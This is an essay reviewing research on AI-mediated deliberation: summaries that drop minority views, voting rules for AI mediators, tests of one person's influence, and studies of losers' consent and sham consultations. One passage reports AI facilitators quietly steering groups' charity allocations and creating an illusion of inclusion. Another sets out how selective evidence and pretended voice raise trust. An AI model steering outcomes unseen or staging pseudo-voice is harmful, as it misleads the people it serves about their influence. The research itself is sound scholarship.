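In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned the basis of participants' trust. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by MINT, a research group on the philosophy of AI, they worried that participants saw the machine as objective because they misunderstood its design. Its statements depend on its developers' choices, such as how to combine rankings and tune the models. A participant who knows that an algorithm wrote a statement may still not know which voting rule it used or whom that rule favours.

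If Cohen and Kugelberg are right, participants' belief that the machine was neutral could explain some of their movement towards the group's position. It cannot easily explain why they preferred statements that drew on their critiques, since the machine also wrote the alternatives. An exploratory analysis by Tessler and colleagues also counts somewhat against the objection, because opinions converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. Mediation itself may therefore be the cause. Researchers could test the objection directly by telling half the participants that the developers had chosen a rule that favours majorities instead of one that protects minorities, then checking whether they endorsed the same statements less than the other half did.

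The developers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), discuss these design choices in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, which they first presented a month before the letter, so it is not a reply. They accept that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what the models produce. They see the voting rule as an advantage because it makes the weighting of views explicit and because developers could adjust it to amplify minorities. This partly supports Cohen and Kugelberg, because if developers can raise the influence of minorities, its present level is also their choice.

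### Views lost in the summary

Many consultation tools only summarise responses, without a vote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on this task. The researchers collected 300 opinions from Americans on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, read an AI summary of other people's opinions and rated it on measures including how well it represented their view. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, which then scored each summary against every opinion it was based on, from 0 to 1.

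The models' overall scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as a model received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They also asked people whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. Every model represented the people who said yes less well than it represented the others. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002.

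The two methods mostly picked out different people. Someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave an unusual answer without realizing it, while someone who was unsure about tariffs felt unusual even though many others shared that view. An institution that wants to check its summaries for lost minority views therefore needs to decide whether it is looking for people whose views are rare or people who think their views are rare.

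A gap of 0.08 is about as large as the difference between the best and worst models' overall scores. However, the scoring model's judgments correlated only moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.48), though far better than those of the best general-purpose model (about 0.20). If the scoring model is less accurate on unusual opinions than on common ones, some of the gap may be its own error. A lower score is also not always unfair, because a one-page summary should usually give less space to a view that 2% of people hold than to one that 60% hold.

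*When Models Disagree* (2026) proposes a way to find doubtful summaries when there is no correct version to compare them with. It uses 1,260 public comments to the US Department of Agriculture about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. Several models interpret the same comments, and their disagreements show which interpretations need checking. This should catch mistakes that only one model makes, but not an omission that all the models share. Shared omissions are a serious concern because all 18 models in the earlier study represented self-described minorities less well.

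### Views lost in prediction

In the Habermas Machine, one model writes candidate statements and a second predicts how each participant would vote on them. Participants then vote only on a shortlist chosen using those predictions. With a shortlist of four, the system writes 64 candidates, so participants never see 60 of them. If the second model predicts a participant's preferences incorrectly, the statement she would have liked best may be among those 60, and she can't vote for it.

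Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that a fair system must predict everyone's views equally well. They warn that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking a participant a clarifying question when the model is unsure about her. Correcting a prediction would give participants some of the process control that a party gains by correcting an AI summary before an arbitrator uses it. But checking all 64 positions would take longer than writing the opinion, so participants would probably check only a few.

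Models can also be used more drastically, to stand in for people throughout a discussion. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 real groups that had discussed a Wason task, a well-known logic puzzle. Each simulated member started from the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. The simulated groups reached full agreement more often than the real ones, by 34 percentage points in one mode and about 44 in another, after adjustment for differences in how people and models took part. About a fifth of the real participants had never posted anything, whereas the simulated ones almost always did.

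A logic puzzle has a correct answer, so people may converge on it differently than on a political question. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat simulated agreement as evidence of what a group would have decided, because the simulation may have no equivalent of a person who would have held out against the others.

Models also produce different kinds of arguments from the people they imitate. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments from the public. In the public's comments, 5.8% of claims came from personal experience and 16% were procedural. In the models' comments, the figures were 0.8% and 60%. The models' comments agreed most with those from government and industry, which are similar to them in style. An agency that relied on simulated comments would therefore miss much of what only the people affected could tell it.

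### Views lost in the vote

A system can represent everyone's preferences accurately and still give some people no influence. In an invented example, five people rank four statements about the voting age:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Lower it to 16 | Try 16 in local elections | Keep it at 18 | Raise it to 21 |
| Two people | Keep it at 18 | Try 16 in local elections | Raise it to 21 | Lower it to 16 |

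The Schulze method chooses "lower it to 16" because a majority prefers it to each of the other options, even though two of the five people rank it last. If one of those two left, the result would stay the same. If one of the other three left, the remaining four would split evenly between lowering the age and the local trial, and the result could change. The method treats every ballot alike, but in this group only members of the majority can affect the result by leaving.

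In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes the Schulze method a poor way to find common ground. They note that minorities had influence in the Habermas Machine only on average, and they want a guarantee for every group. They build on economist Hervé Moulin's idea of the proportional veto core. Under this rule, 40% of a group can block a statement if they all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 60% of the options. A smaller group of objectors must agree on more alternatives.

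In the example, the two people prefer all three other statements (75% of the options) to lowering the age, so they can block it. The other three can block a statement if they all prefer more than 40% of the options to it, so they can block both keeping the age at 18 and raising it. That leaves only the local trial, which is everyone's second choice.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because near-identical statements do not split the vote under it. Chooi and colleagues reply that this property can work against minorities. If a model wrote 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insulted a minority, the insult could win if a slight majority preferred it. The minority could block it under the proportional veto.

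Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules using a language model that simulated 100 voters with varied backgrounds ranking 100 statements. Each rule used only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated what share of the voters one would have to ignore before no group could block the rule's choice. On abortion, that share averaged 0.1% for a rule based on vetoes, 1.1% for the Schulze method and 8.7% for plurality voting, in which the statement with the most first choices wins. In these simulations, the Schulze method usually came close to satisfying the guarantee.

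A bigger problem appeared when a language model wrote the compromise itself. Its statements on abortion did well with varied voters (0.6%), but with only conservative voters the figure rose to 23%, worse than the 18% for a statement chosen at random, even though the model had been given 20 of the group's own statements. On the other five topics, the figures for conservative voters were between 2% and 4%. The model may have written what the general public would accept rather than what this group wanted. All the voters were simulated, so the exact figures may not hold for real conservatives, but the result suggests that an AI mediator can fail to reflect the views of nearly everyone in a group.

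In very large groups, combining opinions in stages can also erase a minority's objection. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. Suppose 100 of the residents share an objection and one of them sits at each table. If every table's statement follows its majority, the objection disappears in the first round. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, ten statements would include it. The method does, however, let participants read the statement from each round and see where their view dropped out.

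### Testing whether one view matters

A direct test of influence is to change or remove one person's view, run the system again and see whether the result changes. Language models usually include some randomness, so the result may also change when the input does not. The test has to subtract this ordinary variation:

influence = share of reruns with a different result when the view is missing − share with a different result when the input is the same

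In an invented example, a council uses AI to combine residents' opinions about closing a street to cars. One resident depends on a carer who drives her to appointments. The system's first statement recommends an exemption for disabled residents. To find out whether her opinion made a difference, the council reruns the system 20 times with the same opinions and 20 times without hers, and counts how often the exemption is missing in each set. The table shows what it might find with two systems.

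| | Same opinions | Without her opinion | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive system | 3 of 20 (15%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 percentage points |
| Responsive system | 3 of 20 (15%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 55 percentage points |

Without the subtraction, she would seem to have 20 points of influence on the unresponsive system, most of which is chance. With 20 reruns of each kind, the margin of error is about ±23 points, so even the remaining 5 points may be chance, but the responsive system's 55 points are clearly more than chance. With 2,000 reruns of each kind, the margin would be about ±2 points.

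The council must decide beforehand what counts as a different result. If it counted any change in wording, almost every rerun would count as different and the test would be useless. If it checked only whether the statement supported closing the street, it would miss changes to the exemption. The council could ask people who don't know which opinions were used to read each statement and record whether it includes the exemption.

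A low score can also have an innocent explanation. If eight residents ask for the same exemption, removing one request may change nothing, even if the eight together determined the result. The council should also test removing all eight at once. If the result still doesn't change, the system is ignoring them.

Rewriting an opinion without changing its meaning tests whether the system rewards good writing. It would be doing so if the exemption appeared more often when the resident's two clumsy lines became a polished paragraph. A council could use this test to check whether the system is fair to people who write in a second language.

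The Habermas Machine is harder to test because people take part in every round. Researchers could rerun the models on stored opinions, but participants' memory of earlier statements would affect their votes on each new set. The experiment that withheld critiques avoided this problem by having each group rank statements written with and without them. But it measured the effect of all the critiques together, so one member's critique might still have had no effect.

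### Equal influence may be small

People can have equal influence on the result and still have very little, as in a large consultation, or none, as in a system that ignores all its input.

*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) defines equal say mathematically. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses between options whose benefits are unknown at first. In the multi-agent version, each choice benefits several people by different amounts. The system learns what people like and sets a probability of choosing each option. Under this definition, the system is procedurally fair if each of *N* people controls 1/*N* of the total probability, all of it on her favourite option or options. This is narrower than what psychologists mean by procedural justice, since it concerns only decision control and leaves out respect and explanation.

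Suppose three colleagues choose between two restaurants every week. Two of them enjoy only the first and one enjoys only the second. Each controls a third of the probability, so an equal say means going to the first restaurant two-thirds of the time. Caiata and colleagues score other policies by how much of each person's third fits on her favourite:

| Aim | First restaurant | Second restaurant | Equal-say score |
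|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Equal enjoyment | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Greatest total enjoyment | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

If all three colleagues' enjoyment is equal, the first restaurant's two fans need two-thirds of the probability between them but get only half. The third colleague gets her full third, so the score is 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6. Caiata and colleagues prove that equal say and fair outcomes can require different policies, in which case a system's designers have to choose between the two.

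The definition gives no weight to compromise. For the five people who disagree about the voting age, it would give a 60% chance of lowering the age and a 40% chance of keeping it at 18. It would never choose the local trial, although everyone ranks that second. Caiata and colleagues accept this drawback because they think a good second choice cannot make up for having no say. Their argument is stronger for choosing restaurants, where the third colleague will get a turn, than for a decision that a lottery would settle once.

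The definition gives the influence test a standard to meet. If any one of the five switched her favourite from one of these two options to the other, the probabilities would move by the same 20 percentage points. With 1,000 people, they would move by 0.1 points. A tester would need nearly a million reruns of each version to detect an effect that small when the result varies as much as in the council example. For a large consultation, it is more practical to change the views of 100 people at a time and compare groups, such as people who wrote two lines and people who wrote two pages.

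## Do people accept losing when AI has run the deliberation?

A group can give everyone equal influence and still reach a decision that many of its members oppose. Losers' consent is those members' acceptance of the decision despite still disagreeing with it. For example, if a council closes a street to cars after a consultation, a woman who opposed the closure gives losers' consent when she still thinks it a mistake but obeys the signs and takes part in the next consultation. If the discussion had changed her mind, her acceptance would not show losers' consent, because she would no longer oppose the closure.

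Political scientists mostly study losers' consent, the losing side's willingness to accept a result, in the context of elections. When AI runs a deliberation, getting that consent can become a problem before anyone votes, because people who dislike the use of AI may stay away even though the decision will still apply to them.

### Who would take part

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked 1,850 German adults how interested they would be in joining an online deliberation. The sample resembled the population in age, gender, region and education, and the researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. The study covered 12 tasks, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions and flagging disruptive behaviour. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, three carried out by "AI tools" and three by "human moderators", in a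 random combination.

After each description, people rated their interest in taking part and the quality they expected, with questions on trust, fairness and whether people like them would find it hard to get their voices heard. When humans did the task, 47.4% were interested, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. This AI penalty, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call it, is about 0.15 of a standard deviation for interest and 0.22 for expected quality, a little less than the fairness gap between human and AI judges.

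The experiment may slightly exaggerate the penalty, because each person read about both humans and AI and could compare them, while a real invitation would describe only one. But people in the survey knew about as much as someone who opens such an invitation, so their first reactions are relevant to recruitment.

People particularly disliked AI for summarising contributions, mapping arguments and combining opinions, the tasks researchers consider it most promising for. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that people rated AI and humans about equally for fact-checking, although AI was arguably less suited to it at the time. Of the 761 people who had no interest in at least one AI-run session, 45% mentioned distrust or fear of AI and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

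The penalty was largest among people who worried about AI's risks to society. On the seven-point scale of interest, it was 0.30 points for someone with average attitudes. The researchers estimated it at about 0.47 for someone whose worry was one standard deviation above average, and 0.13 for someone one standard deviation below. General attitudes to technology made no difference. The penalty was smaller among people who thought AI could develop a personality, consciousness or morals. This fits the relational account, because people who credit a machine with a mind may also think its attention means something.

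Deliberations already attract people who are interested in politics and enjoy thinking hard, and the survey found this pattern again. When AI runs the deliberation, attitudes to AI also affect who takes part. In an invented example, a council invites 1,000 people to an assembly, and half of them worry about AI. If humans ran it, 240 people from each half would come, but if AI ran it, only 180 of the worried half and 220 of the others would. Worried people would still make up 45% of the assembly, so it would look fairly balanced, but a quarter of the worried people who would have come to a human-run assembly would be missing. A survey of participants would leave them out and could overstate how widely the town accepts the result. The German experiment measured only stated interest, so nobody knows how many people would actually stay away.

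### An early test with the EU budget

For *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich ran an experiment in April 2019 on AI that makes a political decision itself. They showed 572 people a chart of how the European Union divides its annual budget. Everyone saw the same chart, but some were told that politicians had decided alone, others that AI had decided alone, and others that politicians had passed a budget proposed by AI.

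People rated the process as less fair and the decision as less acceptable when AI decided alone than when politicians did (a *d* of about 0.3 for each). When politicians passed the AI's proposal, neither rating differed significantly from the ratings for politicians alone. This matches the later finding that giving a human judge the final say in court removes most of the gap in perceived fairness.

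The researchers also measured voice, meaning whether people felt citizens could take part, express their opinions and influence the decision. Ratings were lowest when AI decided alone (*d* about 0.5 below politicians), but were also lower when politicians passed the AI's proposal (about 0.3 below). The average rating was only 1.66 out of 5, and none of the versions gave citizens a direct say in the budget. A human decision-maker therefore seems to have restored the sense of fairness but not the sense that citizens had a say.

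The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its participants in 2019 were imagining a system that calculates a budget, not one that could interview citizens about it. They were also unpaid volunteers, 59% of whom had a higher education. The study measured acceptance by combining three questions about whether people accepted the decision, agreed with it and were satisfied with it. Someone who disagreed with the budget but accepted it would get a middling score, so the measure cannot isolate losers' consent.

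### A vote that everyone lost

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested losers' consent more directly by making every participant lose. The 181 participants were American online workers, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. AI made possible an interview and a display of other people's views, and each participant had one, both or neither.

1. About half of the participants spoke for 45 minutes with an AI voice interviewer about their lives and their views on work.
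2. About a week later, all participants voted on three proposals. These would raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, give domestic applicants strong priority over foreign ones, and use race and gender in hiring to combat inequality.
3. After each vote, about half of the participants saw a display in which each avatar stood for someone who had given an interview. A language model had read the interviews and predicted how far each person would support the proposal, and the avatars ran from opponents on the left to supporters on the right. Participants had to open three profiles, one from each end and one from the middle, and could listen to clips of these people describing their experiences.
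4. Everyone then learned the result, which always went against their own vote.

The table shows how legitimate participants thought the process was, on four measures. Each value is the sum of the effects that Fulay and colleagues estimated, in standard deviations, with the group that had neither part set at zero.

| | Neither | Interview only | Display only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 0 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
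| Trusted the process | 0 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Understood the decisions | 0 | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Would abide by the decisions | 0 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

The display alone raised trust by 0.71 and understanding by 0.77, and neither effect is likely to be due to chance. Participants trusted the process more even though they had lost, and their support for the three policies hardly changed. This is close to what losers' consent requires.

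The evidence that participants would abide by the result is weaker. The display raised the five-question measure of this by 0.34, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.06). On the most relevant question, whether participants would adhere to decisions even if they disagreed with them, the display raised agreement by only 0.14 points, which could easily be due to chance. The result was also simulated, so participants lost nothing by abiding by it and had no way to disobey it.

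The display combined several things, including the spread of opinion, life stories, recorded voices and questions that asked participants to guess how each person would vote. The experiment cannot show which mattered. In follow-up interviews, participants often said they wanted to see how others had voted and why. One who saw no display said "they not giving me nothing to go on". The comparison group learned only that it had lost, so part of the effect may reflect how little people trust a bare announcement. An ordinary table of votes with a paragraph of reasons might have worked nearly as well.

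### Does being heard lead to acceptance?

The interview made participants feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but did not significantly raise their trust. It also seemed to weaken the display's effect on trust. The display raised trust by 0.71 among participants who had not given an interview, but by only an estimated 0.18 among those who had. Participants who had both felt the most heard, but they trusted the process less than those who saw only the display.

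This weakens the claim that people accept a decision because they feel heard. If feeling heard were the main cause of trust, the groups that felt most heard should also have trusted the process most.

However, the interview's small effect on trust is not strong evidence against the claim. If a rise of one standard deviation in feeling heard raises trust by 0.4, an interview that raises feeling heard by 0.51 should raise trust by about 0.2. The estimate was 0.19, and an experiment of this size would usually be too small to detect such an effect. The results count against the idea that feeling heard is enough to produce much trust, but they are consistent with a modest link.

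Answers to the individual questions suggest why the link might be modest. The interview raised agreement with the statement "I felt heard during this process" by two points on a seven-point scale, a very large effect, but barely changed whether participants thought the proposals reflected their opinions and experiences. Agreement that their input was valuable rose by 0.63 points, which could be due to chance. Participants apparently felt listened to without being convinced that what they had said made a difference. If the instrumental account is right, being heard in this way should do little to increase acceptance.

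The questions also work poorly together as a scale. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.55, below the 0.7 that researchers usually look for. Fulay and colleagues are not sure why, but suspect that the question about the proposals was badly worded and hard to answer. If so, the lack of a change on that question may mean little.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interview weakened the effect of the display because people who had given one felt more invested and took losing harder. One interviewed participant said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard". Another possible reason is that interviewed participants saw their own avatar on the display. The model put people on the right side of an issue about 82% of the time. Participants could correct a mistake, but finding one might have shaken their confidence in the other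 avatars.

The weakening may also be due to chance. Fulay and colleagues tested 18 outcomes for a difference of this kind, and about one would be statistically significant by chance alone. Two were significant, trust (*p* = 0.04) and learning about the topics (*p* = 0.01). Each of the four groups had only 42 to 48 people, so the 0.18 has a margin of error of nearly 0.4.

The researchers invited people who had given an interview to return a week later, and recruited new participants who had not given one. Those who came back may have been more patient or more interested than the newcomers. The researchers adjusted for age, politics and other background differences, but could not adjust for everything. The evidence for the effect of the display is therefore stronger than the evidence for the effect of the interview. All participants had also agreed to let strangers hear recordings of their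 voices, which many people would refuse.

### Evidence chosen to fit the result

To make the result believable, the researchers selected profiles that matched it, so participants did not see a fair sample of opinion. People who supported the $30 minimum wage saw profiles with an average predicted support of 41 out of 100 and were told that the proposal had failed. People who opposed it saw profiles with an average of 63 and were told that it had passed.

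The profiles showed real people, but the majority was not genuine. The researchers did not alter the predicted scores because they thought participants would notice if someone who spoke warmly about a higher wage had a low score. One participant suspected that the percentages were invented, but decided the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording on the display.

The experiment tested only displays in which the evidence supported the result, which limits what it shows about real decisions. In a real vote, the display might reveal that the losing side had better arguments or lost by a single vote, and either could make losing harder to accept. The experiment also shows that trust can rise when the evidence is selective, so a high trust rating doesn't prove that a process was sound.

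### Comparing losers with winners

Everyone in the American experiment lost, so it cannot show how much the display narrowed the gap in acceptance between losers and winners. *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, by Billen and Bernhard-Rump, describes an experiment that included both groups. In a simulated citizens' assembly, 1,552 people in Germany spent ten days discussing either euthanasia or online alcohol sales and then decided by majority vote.

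The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the discussion platform. In one, AI suggested opposing views to respond to. In another, AI picked out high-quality comments. Two more had the same features but made their selections at random, and the fifth had no extra features. The random versions help separate the effect of the AI's choices from the effect of showing people any extra comments.

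Winners accepted the decision more than losers did, but the gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views. The version of the AI that suggested opposing views tended to make discussions seem more diverse than most other versions did. Billen and Bernhard-Rump call the overall effects modest.

The researchers could randomly assign the platform but not people's impressions of the discussion. People who resent losing may later remember the discussion as one-sided, which would produce the same pattern. A smaller gap between winners' and losers' acceptance would also show an improvement in losers' consent only if losers became more accepting, not if winners became less so. For example, if winners rate their acceptance 6 out of 7 and losers rate theirs 4, the gap falls to one point whether losers rise to 5 or winners fall to 5.

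Still, the German and American experiments suggest the same conclusion. In the American one, the display's largest effect was on how much participants thought they had learned about other people (1.42 standard deviations). Procedural justice research has concentrated on whether people can speak. In a collective decision, hearing from the other side may matter at least as much, because it shows the losers that the majority is made up of real people with reasons for their views.

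### AI in live groups

Other experiments have put AI into live discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed by text how to divide money among charities. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the groups' choices, giving more weight to groups that agreed more. In the main study, 675 people each took part in three five-minute discussions, one without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators. One facilitator mostly summarised what people had said, while the other asked questions when it detected a problem, such as agreement without reasons.

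| | No facilitator | Summarising AI | Questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard and understood (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages from participants per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in participation (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

People felt about equally heard with and without AI. But when they compared the three discussions at the end, more of them preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive. The records do not support this impression, since participants wrote slightly fewer messages with AI and shared the conversation no more equally. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. Counting messages is a crude test, though, because a facilitator could give a quiet person's one message more influence by repeating it to the group,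 without changing the count.

The facilitators also changed some of the results. Groups with the questioning AI gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower than groups without AI did, and groups with the summarising AI gave it a share 3.8 points lower. These are noticeable losses, since an equal split would give each charity about 33%. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators sometimes repeated one person's unusual proposal, which then became a starting point for the others. A participant who cared about the women's fund might accept a smaller share as the will of her group, without knowing that the facilitator had influenced it.

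The experiment provides little evidence about how people react to losing something important. Most groups agreed closely by the end of the discussion, and nobody had much to lose personally. Participants already felt heard without AI, so their ratings had little room to rise. The experiment also didn't compare the AI with a human facilitator.

*Beyond Moderation* tested an AI that wrote possible consensus statements between rounds of an online political discussion, let participants vote on them and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred the AI-facilitated conversations and their outcomes. The effect was strongest among those who began with the most extreme views, who are often the hardest to satisfy with a compromise. However, liking a consensus statement is easier than accepting defeat in a binding vote.

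### Replacing human moderators

The best evidence comparing AI with human moderators comes from an online platform developed at Stanford University. It is used for Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of the public discusses an issue in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* notes that evidence of the polls' effects came from face-to-face meetings, and examines whether an AI-assisted moderator can achieve some of the same effects at lower cost.

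Siu and Vento describe a Finnish experiment that recruited 671 people from a random sample of 30,000 and randomly assigned them to meet in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with an automated one. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) reports that a Finnish study with these three arrangements found similar changes of opinion in all of them. Earlier work on the online platform also found participants about as satisfied as people at a comparable in-person meeting, but these were separate events, and other differences between them could have hidden an effect of the moderator.

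These results suggest that an automated moderator can run an orderly discussion that affects opinions much as a human-led one does. They don't show that losers accept the outcome equally well, because a Deliberative Poll measures opinions and need not end in a binding decision, so it may not produce any losers. Managing a discussion is also a smaller role than summarising people's views or writing the group's conclusion, the tasks the German public least wanted AI to do.

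A newer Finnish experiment by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, separates some of these roles. In spring 2026, about 400 university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The researchers varied whether students used AI to learn about the topic and whether AI helped to integrate their viewpoints, then measured trust and how students rated the discussion and its outcome. The published abstract gives the design but no results. If only the second use lowered trust, it would suggest that people mind AI handling their opinions more than they mind AI informing them. The choice of topic could complicate the results, because students who dislike AI may object both to the process and to any conclusion that favours AI.

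### Why expectations and experience differ

People expect AI to make deliberation worse, but those who take part in deliberation with AI often like it. In the Habermas Machine experiments, for instance, Tessler and colleagues found that participants endorsed the AI's statements more than those written by human mediators. Several differences between the studies could explain this contrast.

Experience may change people's minds. Someone who has never taken part in an AI-run discussion can judge it only by what she thinks of AI in general, which is why worries about AI's risks predicted the German penalty. After half an hour of taking part, she also knows whether the summary included her point. Fairness heuristic theory would predict this change, since people rely less on a general impression once they have better information.

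The studies also make different comparisons. The German survey compared AI with human moderators, while the charity experiment compared AI with no facilitator at all. Both results could be correct, since a person could prefer a human to AI and AI to no facilitator. The Stanford comparisons avoid this problem by including human moderators, but their results so far cover satisfaction and changes of opinion more than acceptance.

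Another possibility is that few sceptics take part in live experiments. Participants have agreed to join, usually for pay, and those who dislike AI most may decline or leave early. A city that recruits volunteers by post could not count on the same goodwill. Novelty may also make people more accepting, as Parisi and colleagues acknowledge, and this effect could wear off by a fourth or fifth assembly.

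An experiment could separate the effect of experiencing AI moderation from the effect of sceptics staying away. A council could randomly vary whether its invitations describe an AI or a human moderator, and ask everyone invited how fair they expect the process to be. After the discussion, it would ask participants how fair the process was. Suppose the average expectation among everyone invited is 4.5 out of 7 for a human moderator and 4.0 for AI, a gap of 0.5. Among those who attend, the gap in their original answers is only 0.1, and after the discussion it is zero. Then 0.4 points of the apparent change would be due to who attended, and only 0.1 to the discussion itself. The council would also need to ask those who stayed away whether they accept the decision.

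## When does a chance to speak become a pretence?

In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, the researchers fixed every result before anyone voted, yet participants who saw the display of other people's stories still trusted the process more. A council or company that did this to real people would be offering pseudo-voice, a chance to speak that only seems to count.

A consultation can be honest even if the organisers reject what most people asked for. Suppose a council asks 1,000 residents whether to close a street to cars, 700 object, and the council closes it anyway. The consultation was honest if some reply, such as evidence that ambulances depend on the street, could have changed the councillors' minds, and a pretence if they had already signed the building contract. The residents see the same closure in both cases. The difference is what would have happened if they had replied differently,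 which the influence test also measures.

Whether a chance to speak is a pretence also depends on what organisers lead people to expect. In Lind, Kanfer and Earley's timetable experiment, the students who commented after the decision could not change it, but the experimenter had told them so. A council can likewise decide on the closure in advance and consult only on where to put the benches without pretence, as long as it tells people that the closure is already decided.

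Pseudo-voice can occur without anyone lying. An official may intend to consider every reply but work from a summary that leaves out a fifth of them. The people whose replies were left out have no more influence than if she had planned to ignore them.

### Why pretence is tempting

*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) describes an American injury case in which a colleague of MacCoun's attended the settlement conference. The lawyers had agreed a settlement, but the claimant's lawyer feared that she would refuse it because she wanted a judge to hear her. So the judge put on a robe, brought her into an empty courtroom and let her give her account from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. She could still have refused, so she kept control of the decision. But the robe and the witness chair made it look as if a court was hearing her evidence, when no ruling would follow.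 MacCoun also describes an insurance executive who asked how to make clients' meetings with claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

An experiment in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* shows that even a pretended chance to speak can raise people's hopes of winning. The researchers asked 129 students to list unusual uses for a cardboard box and said that the more creative half would win $5. In fact, nobody graded the ideas, and the researchers chose the winners at random and later paid everyone. Some students could explain why their ideas deserved to win, while the others wrote about their home towns. Those who argued their case were more confident of winning, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation. Across the paper's two studies, having a say also made the procedure seem fairer, and higher hopes explained only part of this effect.

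Only half of the students could win, whatever they wrote, so the chance to speak raised more hopes than the contest could satisfy. A public consultation on a street closure may likewise make both supporters and opponents more confident, although one side will lose.

The benefit of having a say can extend to how people behave. *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) reports an economic experiment in which some participants could state their opinion before an authority made a decision. Whatever the authority decided, these participants later treated it more kindly than participants without a say did. An organiser who cared only about goodwill could conclude that it is enough to let people speak, without considering what they say.

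### When speaking makes losing worse

Robert Folger found the opposite of the fair process effect in 1977, two years before he and his colleagues named that effect. In his experiment, a manager repeatedly gave children an unfairly small share of the pay for a task. Some children could tell the manager what they thought was fair. If their share grew over time, having a say made them feel better treated, but if it stayed low, having a say made them feel worse treated. Researchers call the second result the frustration effect. Lind and Tyler thought it was rare, and most research since has found that having a say helps.

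Repeated losses can make a chance to speak look like a pretence. A single refusal has many possible explanations, but someone who speaks up every time and never gets anything may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that nobody is listening. If each of five honest consultations has an even chance of going a person's way, independently of the others, about 3% of people will lose all five. Among 10,000 regular participants, that is over 300 people who may understandably but mistakenly suspect a pretence.

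Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that having a say could backfire when participants learned that their peers also thought the outcome was unfair. A person who loses alone may assume that the authority had a good reason, but this is harder to believe if she finds that others made the same argument and got the same refusal. Participants in an online consultation can compare their experiences within hours.

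Suspicion about the authority's motives is a third condition. Kleine and colleagues studied impartial decision-makers, so their participants had little reason to suspect a trick, but employees often do. Among 137 staff of a Dutch healthcare institution, those with more opportunity to give their views spoke up more, but this link was weaker among staff who thought their manager disregarded what they said. Staff who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams. These are correlations from one survey, and conflict may be a cause of speaking up less as well as a result of it. The institution's managers reported slightly more disregard for staff views than the staff did (2.5 against 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 7), so some employees may not have noticed that their manager was disregarding their views.

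People may also hold organisers to promises that were never stated. In experiments with companies that let customers vote, customers inferred that the vote would be representative, that the company would stick to its rules and that it would not suppress the result. They reacted badly if the company did otherwise. When the company kept these promises, voting could soften the disappointment of losing.

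These findings are compatible, because a chance to speak raises perceived fairness while people believe that it counts, and can lower it once they stop believing. A cynical organiser may therefore benefit from a sham consultation if discovery is unlikely enough. Suppose a company gains 0.4 points of goodwill if nobody sees through the sham, and loses 0.8 points if people find out. On average, it gains goodwill as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three.

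### Overruling a citizens' assembly

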